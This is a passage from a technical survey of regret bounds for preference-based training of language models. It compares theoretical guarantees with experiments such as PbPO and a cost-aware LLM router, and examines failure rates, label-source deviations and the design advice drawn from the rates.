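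Ignoring the deviations can make regret much larger. Shi and colleagues construct a problem on which an ordinary optimistic algorithm has regret of order ω · √K, or K if that is smaller. For K = 10,000 and ω = 10, this is 1,000, compared with 60 for √(K/M) + ω with M = 4 sources. The ordinary algorithm sizes its confidence set for random noise only, so biased labels can push the true preferences out of the set. Because it is optimistic, the algorithm then keeps choosing a response that only looks good. The remedy is to give less weight to comparisons in directions where the algorithm has little data, because a few biased labels can move the estimate most there.

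The remedy depends on an assumed upper limit for ω. If the true value exceeds that limit, the theorem guarantees only the trivial bound of K.

### Why a smaller delta does not help

Delta accounts for bad luck but not for wrong assumptions, which are the same in every run. Neither T · ζ² nor ω contains delta, so asking for more confidence raises only the other terms.

The table uses the bound of Hong and colleagues as published, with eta = 1, d = 10, a million candidates and ζ = 0.05. It leaves out constants.

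| Rounds | d · ln(NT/delta), delta = 0.05 | d · ln(NT/delta), delta = 0.000001 | T · ζ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 260 | 368 | 25 |
| 1 million | 306 | 414 | 2,500 |
| 100 million | 352 | 461 | 250,000 |

The imperfect class adds little to the bound at 10,000 rounds, but at 100 million rounds it accounts for more than 99% of the bound for any choice of delta.

### Exact solutions and gradient steps

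The theorems also assume that the algorithm can solve its optimization problems exactly. Greedy sampling requires the least optimization, but even its Gibbs policy can't feasibly be computed exactly for a language model, because the normalizing constant is a sum over all possible responses. Developers instead train a policy to approximate it. By the formula from the section on KL regularization, a policy whose KL divergence from the intended Gibbs policy is 0.1 loses 0.1/eta per round under the fitted reward. At eta = 1, that adds up to 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. This loss grows linearly with the number of rounds, and the logarithmic regret bounds don't include it.

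Optimistic and pessimistic methods must also search a confidence set, which Wu and colleagues call typically infeasible outside tabular and linear problems. Jia's method, preference-based policy optimization (PbPO), shows what happens to such a search in practice. In the version that the theory covers, each episode has two steps:

1. An exploring policy, chosen to be as uncertain as possible relative to the previous policy, supplies one response, and the previous policy supplies the other. The algorithm obtains one label for the pair.
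2. The algorithm keeps every reward whose log-likelihood is close to the maximum. It then picks the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over the previous policy, judged by the least favourable of these rewards.

The second step uses pessimism, as the offline methods do, and the exploring policy has the same role as the enhancer in Ye and colleagues' work. With probability at least 1 − 3 · delta, regret after K episodes is of order d · √K divided by the slope constant, up to logarithmic factors. Jia also proves a lower bound of order d · √K.

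Jia calls the second step "generally intractable" for neural networks and instead trains two models against each other. Some gradient steps train the reward model to score the new policy no higher than the old one, with a penalty of β times the loss in log-likelihood. Others train the policy to score well under that reward model. Nothing guarantees that either model reaches its optimum, and delta no longer appears in the algorithm.

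The penalty also corresponds to a much smaller confidence set than the theorem's. If B = 1, an exact solution for the reward model has a log-likelihood within 4/β of the maximum. This limit is 100 for β = 0.04, one of the two best values in Jia's tests. The theorem's limit is of order d · ln(K/delta), or about 50,000 for 4,096 features, 9,600 labels and delta = 0.05. If the code follows the formula, the experiments restrict the reward model to a much smaller set than the proof needs to keep the true reward among the candidates.

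Jia tested the practical version on LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2-7B, with GPT-4 supplying the labels. Training lasted 300 episodes of 32 pairs each. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks: BBH (reasoning), AGIEval, ARC-C and MMLU (mostly knowledge), and GSM8K (school mathematics).

| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 48.4% | 63.6% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 65.9% |
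| Online DPO | 50.8% | 67.2% |
| Online PPO | 49.9% | 67.6% |
| PbPO, one reward per response | 57.1% | 71.8% |
| PbPO, one reward per token | 57.6% | 72.4% |

PbPO had the highest score on every benchmark except BBH with Qwen2, where a method that imitates the best of ten sampled responses scored 0.2 points higher. In ablations on LLaMA2-7B, accuracy fell when Jia removed the exploring policy, and fell further when an ordinary reward model replaced the adversarial one.

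These gains are sizeable, but they are not evidence for the regret bound, because the benchmarks measure correct answers and Jia does not measure regret. Even ignoring constants and the slope, the bound of d · √K falls below one per episode only after d² labels, which is about 17 million here, while the experiments used 9,600. In SE-POPO's experiments, the algorithm in the code similarly differed from the one in the theorem.

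### A test where the assumptions hold

Wu and colleagues' simulations avoid these gaps because their problem, with six responses and five-dimensional linear models, is small enough to match their theory. The simulations cover both general preferences and the Bradley–Terry case from the section on KL regularization.

For Bradley–Terry preferences, the competitor adds an uncertainty bonus with a weight of 0.3 or 0.5, and a weight of zero would give greedy sampling. For general preferences, the enhancer of Ye and colleagues was too expensive to compute, so Wu and colleagues used the tournament heuristic instead, with one or three entrants. (With only one entrant, the tournament has nothing to choose between, so that version is hardly optimistic.)

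With eta set to 1, greedy sampling did almost as well as its competitors in both settings, which supports the claim that a bonus is unnecessary at that value. The result doesn't show how greedy sampling behaves at eta = 50 or when the true preferences lie outside the class.

### How often do runs go badly?

Delta is a failure rate, so testing it requires many complete training runs. Jia averages over three random seeds. If a method failed in 63% of runs, all three runs would still succeed 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 runs without a failure. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about 3 million, which nobody will do for a large model.

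Simulations take little enough compute for this, but the simulation studies in the earlier sections mostly report average regret. Kang, for instance, reports only the mean of 50 runs. Wu and colleagues compare how fast regret grows but do not report how often it exceeds a given level.

Counting violations of the published bounds would not help much either. The bound calculated in the first section is about 208,000, but regret in that problem cannot exceed 10,000. No run can violate the bound, so its true failure rate is zero whatever the value of delta. Measuring the regret that the worst 5% of runs exceed, and how this level changes with T, eta and the number of candidates, would be more useful.

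### Choosing among language models

Anjarlekar and colleagues measure such a frequency for a smaller problem. Their router, introduced in the second section, chooses among already trained language models that differ in price. The operator wants at least a fraction 1 − ε of the T responses to be satisfactory, with probability at least 1 − δ. This requirement concerns the responses users actually receive, whereas most regret bounds concern expected values.

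Because of random variation alone, the router's expected satisfaction rate must be above the target to meet it reliably. If the target is to satisfy users with 80% of 1,000 responses, even a router that already knew every user's preferences would need an expected rate of about 82.1% to meet it with probability 95%, and about 86% to meet it with probability 99.9999%.

The router computes an upper confidence bound on each model's chance of satisfying the user. It also keeps a running deficit, which grows when satisfaction falls below the target plus a safety buffer and shrinks when satisfaction is higher. For each request, it chooses the model with the lowest value of

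price − deficit · (upper bound on satisfaction).

A large deficit therefore pushes it towards better and usually more expensive models. For large enough T, the theorem guarantees the required satisfaction with probability at least 1 − delta, but it bounds the extra cost over the best fixed routing rule only in expectation. The theorem also assumes a fallback model that satisfies users with a known probability above the target.

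In simulations with T = 1,000 and delta = 0.05, Anjarlekar and colleagues ran each method 1,000 times and counted how often it met the target. If the true rate is 95%, the measured rate has a standard error of 0.7 points. Their router met the target at close to the required 95% rate or above it, but a competing router that controlled only expected satisfaction did not. At a target of 80%, removing the deficit or the safety buffer made routing cheaper but reduced the success rate to nearly zero.

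The theorem's constants are still far too large for 1,000 requests. Its formula sets the buffer at 5 · √(2 · ln(4/delta)/T), or 0.47, which raises a satisfaction target of 80% to 127%. With a 95% reliable fallback, the buffered target becomes attainable only after about 9,700 requests. The simulations therefore support the router's design more than they support the theorem's numbers.

In a test with real models, the router chose among five language models to answer 100 queries from the WildBench benchmark. A judge model scored each response on six qualities, and a logistic formula with fixed weights turned the scores into simulated satisfaction. As the required satisfaction fell, the router used the cheapest model more often. Realizability holds by construction, because the formula has exactly the form that the router assumes. Routing is also much easier than training a language model, because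 the router has only five models to choose from and six weights to learn.

### Rates as design advice

Theorists can reply that a bound can be useful without predicting regret. Shi and colleagues say their bounds give "actionable guidance" on when to collect labels from more sources. The two terms in their bounds balance when the number of sources, M, is about K/ω², where K is the number of episodes. With 10,000 episodes, additional sources help until there are about 100 if ω = 10, but only until there are about four if ω = 50. A project with a larger ω would do better to improve its instructions to annotators than to hire more annotators.

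Without deviations, average regret per episode is of order d/√(K · M), so K and M affect the rate only through the total number of labels, K · M. Labeling each pair four times then gives the same rate as labeling four times as many pairs once each.

Such advice does not depend on the exact constants, but it can fail when two rates hide very different constants. In the section on general preferences, the greedy algorithm had the better rate, but its bound became the smaller one only after several hundred billion rounds. Advice from explicit counterexamples is safer. The coin-flipping sources make every algorithm fail, a single misleading label makes greedy offline learning fail at any sample size, and neither argument has a hidden constant.

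Applying the advice also requires an estimate of ω, which measures how far the sources deviate from an ideal judge whom nobody can consult. Disagreement between sources gives a lower limit on ω. If two sources' preference probabilities differ by ten percentage points on average, at least one of them deviates from the ideal by an average of five points or more, so ω is at least 500 over 10,000 episodes. This method would miss a bias that all the sources share, because it produces no disagreement.
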